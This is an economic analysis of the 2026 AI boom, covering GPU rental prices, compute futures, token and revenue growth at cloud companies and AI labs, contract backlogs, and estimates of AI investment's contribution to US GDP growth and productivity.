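On November 24, SemiAnalysis told clients in a note that "we are starting to see signs of a broader pricing cooldown," as The Information and Parekh (2026) reported in *AI*. Most of the later coverage traces back to this note. A Cailian Press story, carried by SpaceX资讯 (2026) in *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell GPU租金最高约35% 并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片*, reports that SpaceX had cut the price of small Blackwell clusters from $15.00–15.50 an hour to $10–12, about what large customers like Anthropic and Google pay. It also reports that Anthropic would not renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s, which SpaceX was offering to new tenants for early 2027 at about $5 an hour.

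Some independent evidence supports the note. Ornn's transaction data showed the B300 down 24% from its October peak, the H200 down 16% and the B200 down 9%. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* also reported a sudden surplus of servers.

Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, disputed the interpretation. He said that deployments of up to about 5,000 GPUs were getting cheaper, but some tightly connected clusters were getting more expensive and SpaceX's average price was rising (EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX’s Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026)). Musk has an obvious reason to say so, but SpaceX's average price could rise even as it cut prices for small customers.

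The returned H200s are also a small part of Anthropic's business with SpaceX. At $5 an hour, 50,000 GPUs cost about $180 million a month. Anthropic is due to pay SpaceX $3.1 billion a month once all the contracted capacity is running, according to 凤凰网's *马斯克再谈SpaceX算力对外租赁，嘲讽对手是“伪超大规模厂商”* (2026). The returned chips account for about 6% of that and are all older models, so returning them could be routine. A bigger warning for SpaceX is that Anthropic executives reportedly told analysts the leases wouldn't continue past the middle of 2027, though Musk says Anthropic will probably want more capacity.

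Within days, several prices were rising again. In the week to November 28, H200 rents rose 14.7% and B200 rents rose 4.7%, while B300 rents fell another 5.7%. H100 rents had also dipped after their May peak, but H200 and Blackwell rents still reached new highs in the autumn. A few weeks of lower prices are therefore weak evidence of a lasting change.

If rents keep falling, more supply could be the reason. New US rules stop Chinese companies from using advanced chips in Southeast Asian data centers, which should leave more chips for American customers. JPMorgan expected shipments of AI chips to grow from 16.3 million in 2026 to 23.3 million in 2027. *SemiAnalysis重磅报告来袭！美国芯片或会过剩 已看到价格降温迹象* (马, 2026) reports that SemiAnalysis cut its forecast of world spending on accelerators in 2028 from $1.04 trillion to $758 billion, which it blamed partly on softer demand and tighter financing, but that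 it didn't expect demand for computing to collapse.

Even SpaceX's reduced price of $10 to $12 is about three times the B300's break-even rent before running costs. The cut removed the extra amount small customers had been paying but left most of the scarcity premium.

### Compute futures

A futures contract fixes a price today for something delivered or settled later. If GPU futures traded actively, the price for 2028 would show what traders expected computing to be worth that year. CME Group, which runs several large US exchanges, planned to launch futures on Silicon Data's H100 and B200 indices on October 5, 2026. Each contract would cover a month's rental of one GPU (金融界's *两款算力期货，10月5日挂牌* (2026)). At $2.74 an hour, an H100 contract would be worth about $2,000.

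CME missed the launch date because it lacked approval from the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), Campbell reported in *Wall Street's GPU Futures Push Stalls at the CFTC*. At the end of October, the regulator had more than 100 responses to its request for comments and was still deciding how to treat such contracts, according to *CFTC weighs approach to compute derivatives as AI economy expands* (Srinivasan, 2026). Intercontinental Exchange, a rival of CME, plans similar contracts based on Ornn's index. For now, the nearest substitute is a contract on the prediction market Kalshi for the average H200 rent in January 2027.

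GPU futures could be unusually informative because nobody can store computing. If oil for delivery next year becomes much more expensive than oil today, traders can buy oil now, store it and sell it later, which pulls the two prices together. But an unused GPU-hour is lost, as 杨 points out in *CME将于10月5日推出GPU算力期货，追踪H100与B200租赁成本*. The futures price could therefore move far from today's rental price, and it would mostly reflect expectations, plus a premium for risk.

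The price of an H100 contract would still be a poor forecast of AI progress, because far better chips may have replaced the H100 by 2028 and made it cheap to rent. The contract would also be an imperfect hedge. The Next Web's *AI compute becomes a tradable commodity on 5 October* notes that two clusters with identical chips can perform differently depending on how their owners connect and configure them.

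### What rents reveal about capability

An advance in AI capability can move the index in either direction, because a better model makes an hour of GPU time more valuable, while better software reduces the hours each task needs. Suppose customers will pay $20 for a task that takes two GPU-hours, or up to $10 an hour. If new software does the task in one GPU-hour, they can pay up to $20 an hour, but the same number of tasks needs only half as many GPUs. Rents rise if customers respond with enough extra tasks, and fall if they don't.

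The rise in GPU rental prices in early 2026 is fairly good evidence that customers found the AI models then on sale more useful than earlier ones. They paid more for computing, even on four-year-old chip designs, while supply was growing quickly, which is hard to explain otherwise. The price rise is much weaker evidence that a takeoff had begun, because demand for a popular product during a chip shortage would have had the same effect.

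Indices also cover only a small part of the world's AI computing. The big labs get most of theirs through contracts of four or five years, and companies such as Google run much of their AI on chips they own. Prices on the open market can therefore exaggerate changes in total demand. For example, if customers hold 95 of every 100 GPUs on long contracts and demand rises by two GPUs, the new customers need 40% of the five that are left.

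Like capex, rents don't show how a lab divides its GPUs between research and customers. A lab that moved thousands of GPUs to research might run short of capacity for customers and rent more on the open market, as AI labs did in early 2026. The resulting rise in rents would look just like one caused by new customers.

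## Is the use of AI growing as fast as the hardware?

The use of AI is growing faster than the supply of chips when measured in tokens. Google's customers put more than four times as many tokens through its models in the third quarter of 2026 as a year earlier, while Epoch AI estimates that compute capacity grew by a factor of 2.6. Use seems to lag behind when measured in money. Sales at the three largest cloud companies rose 56% over the same year, while their capex rose about 85%.

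AI use is a different kind of evidence from hardware orders. Companies serve tokens only in response to requests, so the number served today doesn't depend on whether investors are right about demand in 2028.

In a shortage, use can't grow faster than capacity. Andy Jassy told investors in the summer that even $220 billion of capex wouldn't let Amazon meet all of its 2026 demand, according to ABC News. In February, Logan Kilpatrick of Google guessed that the gap between supply and demand was growing by a "single digit %" every day, according to PC Gamer's *'The compute bottleneck is massively under appreciated' says Google AI Studio lead* (2026). Even at 1% a day, the gap would grow 38-fold in a year, so that rate can't have lasted long. If both men are broadly right, the growth in use during 2026 shows how fast companies filled new capacity, and demand may have grown faster.

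### How many tokens companies serve

The table gives a recent token count for each of four companies. A token is about three quarters of an English word. Companies choose when to publish these counts, and they count different things. An API is the connection a customer's software uses to send requests to a model.

| Company | Tokens | Period | What the total covers | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
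| Google | Nearly 32 billion a minute | Third quarter of 2026 | Customers' direct API use of Google's own models | 4.6 times in a year |
| OpenAI | Over 15 billion a minute | March 2026 | API use | 2.5 times in six months |
| Microsoft | Over 500 trillion in a year, or about 1 billion a minute | Year to June 2025 | Models it serves through its Foundry APIs | Over 7 times in a year |
| OpenRouter | Over 1 trillion a day, or about 0.7 billion a minute | Late 2025 | Requests it passes on to many companies' models | Roughly 10 times in a year |

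Adding these totals could double-count requests that go through OpenRouter to Google models. OpenRouter's customers are also unusual because most are developers who like to switch between models, so its data is better for tracking market shares than total use.

Google's series is the most useful because it is recent and regular. *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) lists 7 billion tokens a minute in the third quarter of 2025, then more than 10 billion, 16 billion, 22 billion and nearly 32 billion in the next four quarters. Usage grew by roughly 40% to 60% each quarter, and the last two percentage increases were the smallest. Usage is doubling about every five and a half months, but the growth rate isn't rising.

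The series covers only what Alphabet's *2025 Q3 Earnings Call* (2025) describes as direct API use, and leaves out Google Search and the Gemini app. In October 2025, Google said all its products together processed 1.3 quadrillion tokens a month. The API alone now processes about 1.4 quadrillion a month.

### Why token counts grow faster than work

Token growth has several parts:

tokens = users × tasks per user × tokens per task

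The last part, the number of tokens per task, has probably changed the most. These tokens include the customer's input, the model's answer, and the reasoning tokens the model generates while working through a problem, which it usually doesn't show in full. OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz found in *State of AI* (2025) that the average request to a model grew from about 1,500 tokens to over 6,000 between early 2024 and late 2025. Over the same period, the share of OpenRouter's traffic going to models that reason before answering rose from almost none to more than half.

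Agents increase the total further, because at each step of a task the model typically reads everything that came before. Suppose an agent starts with 5,000 tokens of instructions and adds 1,000 at every step. Over 20 steps, the model reads 290,000 tokens. Over 40 steps, it reads 980,000, more than three times as many. Much of this is text the model has already read, and AI companies can store the work done on it to reduce the computing needed to read it again. A token count that includes this stored text will exaggerate the growth in computing.

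Google's user numbers give a rough idea of how much of the growth comes from more customers and how much from heavier use by each one. Monthly users of the Gemini app rose 54% in a year, from 650 million to over 1 billion. The app's users aren't the API's customers, but if the number of API customers had grown at the same rate, each would be using about three times as many tokens as before, on average.

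The price per token has also fallen, so token use and revenue can grow at very different rates. For example, a company might pay an AI provider for twice as many tasks as it did a year earlier, with each task using five times as many tokens. If the price per token has fallen by four fifths over that year, the company uses ten times as many tokens, but the provider's revenue from it only doubles.

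| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks a day | 1,000 | 2,000 | × 2 |
| Tokens per task | 10,000 | 50,000 | × 5 |
| Tokens a day | 10 million | 100 million | × 10 |
| Price per million tokens | $10 | $2 | ÷ 5 |
| Revenue a day | $100 | $200 | × 2 |

The provider could truthfully announce tenfold growth in tokens, but the customer gets only twice as much done, at the same 10 cents a task. If the provider's computing cost per token fell as fast as the price per token, the provider would need only twice as much hardware. In this case, revenue is a better guide than tokens to both the work done and the chips required.

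### Cloud revenue compared with capex

Cloud companies report revenue every quarter under accounting rules, so it is easier to compare than token counts. Growth has sped up at the three largest. In the third quarter of 2026, AWS grew 39.3%, its fastest rate in nearly five years, and Microsoft's Azure grew 48%, to $33.2 billion. Google Cloud's growth rate rose from 34% in the third quarter of 2025 (PYMNTS, *Pichai Says Gemini App Has 650 Million Downloads*) to 82% in the second quarter of 2026 (Pichai, *Q2 2026 earnings call*) and 103% in the third, when revenue reached $30.7 billion (Kanchwala, *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search*).

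The capex figures below cover whole companies, not only their cloud divisions. AWS revenue and Amazon's capex growth are estimates based on the company's 2025 results.

| Third quarter of 2026 | Cloud revenue, $ billions | Growth in a year | Capex, $ billions | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 46 | 39% | 79 | About 120% |
| Microsoft | 33 | 48% | 45 | 30% |
| Alphabet | 31 | 103% | 51 | About 115% |
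| **Total** | 110 | 56% | 175 | About 85% |

Microsoft is the exception because its revenue grew faster than its capex, but late deliveries held its capex down that quarter. Alphabet's capex was 121% of the cash its operations generated, according to *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026).

The totals don't show that customers are falling behind, because spending comes well before the revenue it produces. Servers bought in September earn almost nothing that month, and a new building may earn nothing for a year or more. Revenue in 2026 comes largely from equipment bought in 2025 or earlier. Capex at these three companies and Meta grew 64% in 2025, close to the 56% growth in cloud revenue that followed. By this comparison, use has roughly kept pace with the hardware, and the 2026 spending can be tested the same way in 2027.

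Cloud revenue also includes a lot of ordinary computing, which makes it hard to see how fast the AI part is growing. If AI made up 20% of AWS's revenue a year ago and the other 80% has since grown by 15%, AI revenue must have grown to about 2.4 times its earlier level to produce total growth of 39%. The 20% and 15% are invented, as Amazon doesn't publish the split. In practice the two parts overlap, because customers who run AI in the cloud also buy more storage and other basic services, according to S&P Global's *Hyperscaler earnings quarterly* (2026).

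Higher prices also account for some of the growth. The GPU rents covered in the previous section rose steeply during 2026, so a cloud company could earn more from the same chips.

### Revenue at OpenAI and Anthropic

The two largest independent AI labs are growing much faster than the clouds.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $10 billion | $16.8 billion |
| Growth from the previous quarter | Nearly 50% | 45% |
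| Compared with a year earlier | Almost 3 times | About 12 times |
| Latest annualized revenue | About $50 billion (end of November) | About $81 billion (end of October) |

OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was between five and six times its level a year before. Capex at the big four, which build much of the labs' computing capacity, rose 84%. The quarterly revenue figures come from The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), Wheatley's *Ahead of IPO, Anthropic reveals its revenue grew 45% sequentially to $16.8B* (2026), and 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's revenue surged 1,127% year over year in Q3 2026* (2026).

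Annualized revenue, or run rate, is revenue from a short period projected over a full year. Companies choose the period and the method. Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* that OpenAI declined to explain its calculation. In *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, Landymore (2026) describes the figure as money from active subscriptions plus a projection of a year's usage from recent data.

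The choice of method greatly affects revenue estimates. On September 29, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was nearing $70 billion. According to the *Wall Street Journal* report that Forlini cites, the run rate was about $50 billion around the same date. OpenAI's actual revenue for the quarter, $10 billion, supports the lower figure. It annualizes to $40 billion, and a company growing by nearly 50% a quarter should end the quarter about 20% above its average for the period, at just under $50 billion. The $70 billion figure must count something else, perhaps contracts that customers had signed but not started paying for.

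OpenAI's run rate was still about $50 billion at the end of November, 20% below what the company had expected. Forlini reports that the poor reception of GPT-6.2 was at least partly to blame. But OpenAI didn't release that model until mid-November, so its reception can't explain why the run rate was flat in October.

Anthropic's revenue run rate rose by $10 billion, or 14%, in October, according to TMTPost's *Anthropic：截至今年10月底，年化营收约为810亿美元* (2026) ("Anthropic: annualized revenue about $81 billion as of the end of October"). Growth had been weaker before that. The run rate at the end of September was $71 billion, only 6% above four times the third quarter's revenue, which suggests that most of that quarter's growth came early. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the slowdown partly to customers who disliked several of Anthropic's models and were impressed by OpenAI's.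 Anthropic warns in its filing that growth may slow sharply, as Ehsan (2026) notes in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*.

Customers seem to move between labs quickly, so a plateau at one lab is weak evidence about total demand. OpenAI's run rate was about the same at the end of November as two months earlier, but Anthropic's rose by $10 billion in October, equal to a fifth of OpenAI's run rate. An analyst who followed only OpenAI in the autumn, or only Anthropic in the summer, could have wrongly concluded that the boom was over.

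### The falling cost of a given capability

Revenue growth understates how much more work AI is doing, because each dollar buys more than it used to. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026), Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. Some costs fall much faster. In less than 18 months from January 2025, the cost of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science fell 750-fold, from about 30 cents a question to 0.04 cents. At the average rate, it would have fallen less than 50-fold.

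If the two labs' customers had spent all their money on work of last year's quality, and prices had fallen 13-fold, they would have bought about 70 times as much work as the year before. The true increase is surely far smaller, because most customers move to better models instead of buying more from the old ones, and the best models stay expensive. Benchmarks may also overstate the ability of cheap models, since developers can tune a small model to do well on familiar kinds of tests without making it reliable at real work.

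By this estimate, a company that wanted only last year's capability, in last year's quantity, could get it for about a thirteenth of the cost. Cheaper and better chips account for some of that saving, and better software for much of the rest. If chips stay scarce while costs fall this fast, customers must be using AI far more or giving it much harder tasks. Both were probably happening in 2026.

### Backlog is not use

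Cloud companies also report a backlog, which is the revenue they expect from signed contracts they haven't yet fulfilled. Like orders, backlog measures what buyers expect, though news stories often present it next to revenue as proof of demand. A lab can sign a seven-year contract before it has served any customers from the new machines.

A cloud provider's backlog can grow much faster than its customers' consumption. Google Cloud's backlog was $155 billion in September 2025, about ten times its revenue for that quarter. By March 2026 it had passed $460 billion, while quarterly revenue had grown by around a third.

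A few customers account for much of this. The table uses figures from around the end of 2025, when the companies' disclosures and press reports made OpenAI's share unusually clear.

| | Backlog, $ billions | Owed by OpenAI, $ billions | OpenAI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 625 | About 280 | 45% |
| Oracle | 523 | About 300 | 57% |
| Amazon (AWS) | 244 | Up to 38 | 16% |
| Alphabet (Google Cloud) | 240 | Not disclosed | Unknown |

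OpenAI alone owed at least $600 billion of the $1.6 trillion total. That is about 12 times its annualized revenue in November 2026. If OpenAI had to renegotiate, more than half of Oracle's backlog would be in doubt, even if AI use did not fall that month.

Anthropic has since become a second customer of this size. Nearly all of its $900.9 billion of commitments is for computing capacity and related infrastructure, according to EconoTimes. Some of those commitments will appear in the backlogs of Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft, so the big clouds' contracts probably depend on the labs even more than they did at the end of 2025. (Several of these suppliers have also invested in the labs that rent from them, which a later section covers.)

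Cloud revenue has a milder form of the same problem. When a lab rents GPUs with money it raised from investors, the cloud company records the payment as ordinary revenue. OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion in 2026, so part of what it pays cloud companies depends on investors' beliefs about its future rather than on sales to its customers. Cloud revenue from a bank that uses AI to answer customers is better evidence of use.

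### What the figures leave out

**Free use.** More than a billion people use the Gemini app each month, and Alphabet doesn't disclose how many pay. Free users add to the load on Google's chips but not to its API count, and they bring in little revenue directly. A company can also change what free users get whenever it chooses. In October, Google removed two of its three models from free accounts, leaving only the lightest. A drop in free users' computing that month wouldn't mean that people had lost interest.

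Some returns from AI appear outside a company's cloud revenue. Jassy has said that shoppers who use Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, are 60% more likely to complete a purchase, though people who ask an assistant about a product may already have been readier to buy. Amazon counts any extra sales as retail revenue.

**Subsidized prices.** Customers who pay less than a service costs to provide may stop using it when the price rises. OpenAI cut prices aggressively in 2026 and had an operating loss of $13.5 billion on revenue of $10 billion in the third quarter. Research accounts for a large part of its costs, so the loss doesn't prove that OpenAI sells tokens for less than they cost to serve, but it does show that customers don't yet cover all of the company's costs. Anthropic lost $567 million on revenue of $16.8 billion in the same quarter, so its sales are stronger evidence that customers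 value AI at close to its full cost.

An agent that fails twice before it succeeds uses about three times as many tokens as one that succeeds on the first try. A better model could get more done with fewer tokens, so a fall in token use might be a sign of progress. Flat monthly subscriptions make wasted tokens more likely, because the customer pays nothing extra for another attempt.

**Research inside the labs.** Labs don't sell the tokens their own agents use to write training code or run experiments, so this work doesn't appear in revenue or customer token counts. This use matters most for an intelligence explosion. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing to mean that the core of the company's business plan is "closing the loop", or building AI that improves AI. Alphabet provides one of the few public clues to the scale of such work. Its shared AI research costs rose 71% from a year earlier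 to $7.7 billion in the third quarter, but that total includes staff pay and doesn't show how much of the research AI systems did.

The start of an intelligence explosion could look to outsiders like weakening demand. A lab that thought its agents had become excellent researchers would have a reason to give them computing power that it would otherwise sell. If it moved a fifth of its chips from customers to research while capacity was short, it would have to turn customers away or slow its service, and its revenue and public token count would fall.

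## How much of US economic growth comes from AI investment?

Estimates of how much AI investment contributed to US economic growth in 2025 range from nearly all of it to almost none. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist, calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92% of growth in gross domestic product (GDP) in the first half of the year, as Fortune (2025) reported. Jan Hatzius, chief economist at Goldman Sachs, put the contribution of AI investment over the whole year at "basically zero." The estimates differ mostly because the two economists treated imports differently. Much of the remaining difference comes from which months and which kinds of spending they counted.

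### How investment and imports enter GDP

GDP is the value of what a country produces in a given period. Statisticians estimate it by adding up spending:

GDP = consumption + investment + government spending + exports − imports

Consumption, investment and government spending all include goods from abroad, so statisticians subtract imports to leave only domestic production. Suppose a cloud company buys $100 billion of servers and $75 billion of that goes to foreign suppliers. Investment rises by $100 billion, imports rise by $75 billion, and GDP rises by $25 billion. If all the servers came from abroad, GDP wouldn't change.

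Subtracting imports when calculating GDP only cancels spending counted elsewhere in the sum, so an import doesn't reduce output. In November 2026 the Russian newspaper *Kommersant* (2026) reported an estimate by the research firm Eyler that imports of AI equipment had taken about 1.5 percentage points off US growth in the third quarter, and wrongly concluded that AI was holding the economy back. GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3% that quarter, but it wouldn't have grown at 5.8% without the imports, because companies would also have invested less.

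To find how much a category adds to growth, economists multiply its size by its growth rate:

contribution to growth ≈ share of GDP × growth rate

A category of spending that makes up 4% of GDP and grows by 25% adds one percentage point to GDP growth. That is half of all growth if the economy grows by 2%, and a quarter if it grows by 4%. AI's share of growth can therefore halve from one year to the next even if AI investment grows at the same rate.

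The official accounts don't report AI investment as a separate category. They do report computers, software, and research and development (R&D), but each of these includes a lot of spending that has nothing to do with AI. Every estimate therefore depends on which categories are included.

### The rival estimates

*Tracking AI's Contribution to GDP Growth*, by Rubinton and Patro (2026) of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, uses a broad definition of AI investment that includes information-processing equipment, software, R&D and data center construction (Wells, *Will AI Investments Pay Off?*, 2026). According to Signal Briefing (2026), these categories added 0.97 percentage points to growth in the first nine months of 2025, compared with 0.81 points from similar categories in 2000, at the height of the dot-com boom. Growth averaged about 2.5% in those nine months of 2025, so these categories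 accounted for about 39% of it.

Three economists at the Bank of Italy subtracted imports for the same nine months. Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, found that technology investment then accounted for around 20% of growth. (The quarterly contributions they give, of about 0.3, 0.6 and 0.2 points, work out closer to 15%.)

Soto and colleagues at the Federal Reserve have produced a similar series that includes power facilities and subtracts some computer imports. By their method, AI investment contributed 0.73 percentage points to the economy's 2.1% growth rate in the first quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP*.

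The newest figures come from economist Menzie Chinn's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (Econbrowser, 2026). In the third quarter of 2026, investment in computers and software was about equal to imports of computers and semiconductors, so the two roughly canceled out.

| Estimate | Period | What counts as AI | Imports | Contribution to growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Furman, in Fortune | First half of 2025 | Information-processing equipment and software | Not subtracted | 92% of growth |
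| Rubinton and Patro | First nine months of 2025 | The same, plus R&D and data center construction | Not subtracted | 0.97 points, about 39% |
| Carpinelli and colleagues | First nine months of 2025 | Information-processing equipment and software | Subtracted | About 0.4 points, 15–20% |
| Hatzius | 2025 | AI investment | Subtracted | "Basically zero" |
| Soto and colleagues | Fourth quarter of 2025 | Computers, software, data centers and power facilities | Partly subtracted | 0.14 points |
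| Soto and colleagues | First quarter of 2026 | The same | Partly subtracted | 0.73 points, about 35% |
| Chinn, in Econbrowser | Third quarter of 2026 | Computers and software | Subtracted, including semiconductors | Close to zero |

Other forecasters' estimates fall within this range. Oxford Economics' *US AI Tracker* (2026) estimates that AI spending added 0.4 percentage points to growth in 2025. Torsten Slok of the investment firm Apollo puts its contribution to recent growth at 1.3 points, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Economist Says AI Investment Added 1.3 Percentage Points to U.S. Growth* (2026). His figure is close to what the other methods would give before subtracting imports.

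### Where each method is weak

Furman's 92% is so high partly because growth was so low in the first half of 2025. GDP shrank at a rate of 0.6% in the first quarter and grew at 3.8% in the second, for an average of 1.6%. If the economy had grown twice as fast with the same technology investment, the share would have been 46%. S&P Global's figure of 80% for the same half-year isn't comparable with Furman's, because it is a share of growth in private domestic demand, which leaves out trade, government and inventories.

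**Software.** Furman's categories cover all information-processing equipment and software, including office laptops and payroll programs. People often omit this when they repeat his number. Wells, for example, attributes the 92% to "AI investments." The distinction matters because companies invest roughly three times as much in software as in computers. In the second quarter of 2025, technology added 4.5 points to the growth of private investment, and software accounted for 3.3 of them. Attributing only a third of the software growth to AI would cut the total for that quarter by almost half. The St. Louis estimate has the same problem because it includes R&D, and companies also do research on drugs and cars.

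**Extrapolated trends.** Another method is to project the trend from before 2023 and count any spending above it as AI spending. This excludes ordinary laptops but requires guessing how many laptops companies would have bought. Suppose spending on computers was 100 in 2022 and is 250 in 2026. If ordinary spending would have grown by 3% a year, AI accounts for about 137 of the 250. If it would have grown by 10% a year, AI accounts for about 104. The gap between the two estimates widens every year, and Soto and colleagues warn that such estimates may become less reliable over time.

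Evercore ISI, an investment research firm, estimated that AI investment accounted for 70% of US economic growth in the first half of 2025 before subtracting imports. Carpinelli and colleagues report that subtracting imports brought Evercore's estimate close to their own, which was about 20%. The treatment of imports can therefore account for most of the difference between estimates.

Nobody knows exactly how much to subtract for imports, because trade statistics don't record whether an imported computer ends up in a data center or a home. Soto and colleagues subtract only computers and their parts, and they reduce that figure in line with the share of capital goods in a wider group of imports. But Michael Waugh of the Minneapolis Fed found that computer hardware makes up only about half of AI-related imports. The rest includes electrical equipment, networking gear and cooling systems. Some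 of that equipment probably goes into the data centers that Soto and colleagues count, in which case their estimate of 0.73 points is too high.

Other errors work in the opposite direction. The price of an imported server can include profit Nvidia earned in the United States by designing the chips. If the accounts don't fully record that profit as an American export, subtracting the server's whole price removes some American output. Carpinelli and colleagues also note that statisticians may misclassify some GPU servers as supplies companies use up rather than as investment.

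Timing adds a lot of noise to the quarterly figures. A server that arrives in September and sits in a warehouse until November counts as an import in the third quarter but as equipment investment only in the fourth. It counts as inventory in between, so total GDP is right, but an analyst who subtracts computer imports from computer investment would understate the contribution in the third quarter and overstate it in the fourth. In the Fed staff's series, the net contribution rose from 0.14 points to 0.73 in one quarter, while the contribution before subtracting imports rose only from about 0.75 to 1.18. The figures for the third quarter of 2026 may be distorted in this way, because *Kommersant* links part of the rise in imports to US tariffs on some semiconductor materials that were due in December.

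The third-quarter figures could also change again. The government first estimated growth at 3.4% (Wiseman, 2026, *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter*). A month later it revised that estimate to 4.3% and raised its figures for both AI investment and AI imports.

### What growth would have been without AI

In accounting terms, AI contributed 92% of growth in early 2025, and the rest of the economy barely grew. That doesn't show what would have happened without the boom, because the money, workers and electricity would have had other uses. Furman made this point when he published the figure. He thought that without AI, interest rates and electricity prices would probably have been lower, and growth elsewhere might have made up about half of the loss. On that guess, the economy would have grown at a rate of about 0.9% instead of 1.6%.

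More evidence of this kind of crowding out came in November 2026. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) shows that private investment other than computers, communications equipment and data centers fell from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%. Adjusted for construction costs, spending on factories fell 22% over the past year, and spending on offices and on warehouses each fell 13%. Housing investment fell in six of the seven quarters to September.

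AI probably caused only some of this decline. Remote work has reduced the need for offices, and many of the factories that companies started with federal subsidies a few years ago are now complete. But AI companies do compete for some of the same resources. Baker (2026), in *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report*, cites reports from several parts of the country that businesses can't find construction workers. He is less sure that AI is raising interest rates. The yield on ten-year government bonds rose by about one percentage point in a year, which many people blame mainly on AI spending, but Baker thinks investors may expect the Federal Reserve to keep rates higher. The Minneapolis Fed's *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (2026) finds that data centers push rates up, though lower housing investment has offset the effect for now.

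### Furman's estimate for 2026

A better way to estimate growth without AI is to simulate it. For his November analysis, Furman ran the Federal Reserve staff's forecasting model of the American economy, FRB/US, with and without the data center boom.

Companies were spending about $840 billion a year on data centers and the computers and communications equipment that fill them, or 2.5% of GDP. Furman compared this with the trend from 2015 to 2022 and found that spending was above trend by 1.3% of GDP in the third quarter of 2026. He assumed that 75% of the extra spending went on imports, with a much higher share for computers (about 90%) than for construction (about 10%). The direct effect on American output is then

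1.3% × 0.25 ≈ 0.3% of GDP

The model also includes indirect effects. Construction workers spend their wages, which adds to output, but the Federal Reserve responds to the extra demand by raising interest rates, which reduces investment elsewhere. These effects nearly cancel out, and GDP is about 0.3% higher and unemployment about 0.1 percentage points lower than they would have been. Based on trade data, the import share could be above 75%. If it were 85%, the direct effect would be only 0.2%.

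Furman's 0.3% is the total increase in the level of GDP since the boom began in mid-2024, or a little over 0.1 points of growth a year. The Fed staff's 0.73 points is an annual rate for a single quarter, which raises the level of GDP by about 0.18%. That one-quarter increase is more than half of what Furman finds for a period of over two years. The staff include all software and power facilities, while Furman includes neither and allows for crowding out.

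Furman's figure could be too low. In *What If?*, which describes the simulations, he cautions that FRB/US tends to show small responses, partly because it captures real offsetting forces and partly because its equations rely on data from calmer times. It also models supply chains and the financial system poorly, and he deliberately left out any productivity gains from using AI.

### The stock market

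AI also raises GDP by making shareholders richer. Investors expect AI to be profitable and bid up share prices, and people whose savings have grown spend more, which economists call a wealth effect. Josh Bivens of the Economic Policy Institute treats this effect and the investment itself as the two ways AI could be keeping the economy out of recession.

Seven companies closely tied to the AI buildout account for about two-fifths of the rise in the value of American public companies since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. Their value more than tripled, while the rest of the market rose by about half. When Furman added the stock market gains to his simulation, the effect on GDP doubled to 0.6%, and the effect on unemployment rose to about 0.3 percentage points.

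About half of AI's estimated effect on the economy comes from shareholders spending money on things like restaurant meals and holidays because they expect AI companies to earn more later. This half of the effect would disappear if share prices fell, even if the models kept improving. Baker thinks stock gains explain much of the growth in consumer spending in the third quarter of 2026, which was 3.8% at an annual rate.

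### Why this share reveals little about capability

AI investment's share of growth could change a lot without any change in AI. If more of the supply chain moved to the United States, so that imports fell from $75 billion to $50 billion of the $100 billion of servers, the contribution to GDP would double from $25 billion to $50 billion with the same number of chips installed.

The share also depends on whether spending is rising, not on how high it is. If companies spent $840 billion this year and the same amount next year, after adjusting for prices, the contribution to next year's growth would be zero. An analyst who used this indicator to track AI would conclude that the boom had ended, even though the total stock of chips was growing faster than at any time before 2026.

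Carpinelli and colleagues trace the other routes by which AI's output enters GDP. A personal ChatGPT subscription counts as consumption, and a foreign company's use of a data center in the United States counts as an export. But when an American bank pays for AI, it counts as an input to whatever the bank sells, like electricity, and GDP rises only if the bank's own output does. Statisticians value the software and research a company produces for itself at cost, so if AI agents let a lab do ten times as much research on the same budget, measured investment wouldn't change.

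Carpinelli and colleagues also measured what technology industries produced rather than what companies invested. These industries contributed about 0.5 percentage points to growth in the first quarter of 2025 and 0.7 in the second, which was about 40% of growth in the first half. This method captures sales of computing as well as construction, but it also includes a lot of chip design, consulting and ordinary IT work.

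### Productivity

If AI is making the economy more productive, workers should produce more per hour, and they are. Output per hour in American businesses outside farming was 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. It rose by 2.2% in 2025, compared with an average of about 1.6% a year over the past 20 years.

But output per hour can rise just because workers have more equipment. Economists therefore also estimate total factor productivity (TFP), which measures how efficiently the economy uses labor and capital together:

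growth in output per hour ≈ TFP growth + capital's share of income × growth in capital per hour

If capital per hour worked grows by 3% and capital earns 40% of income, the additional capital raises output per hour by 1.2%, even if efficiency doesn't improve. Building many data centers can therefore be enough to raise a country's output per hour.

Growth in total factor productivity (TFP) has not picked up. The San Francisco Fed's *Can AI Optimism Raise Inflation?* finds that, after adjusting for how intensively companies use their equipment, TFP has grown by an average of 1.11% a year since ChatGPT came out, compared with a historical average of 1.23%. In 2025, TFP grew by only 0.32%. These figures stop before 2026, when AI use grew enormously, so they can't rule out a more recent effect.

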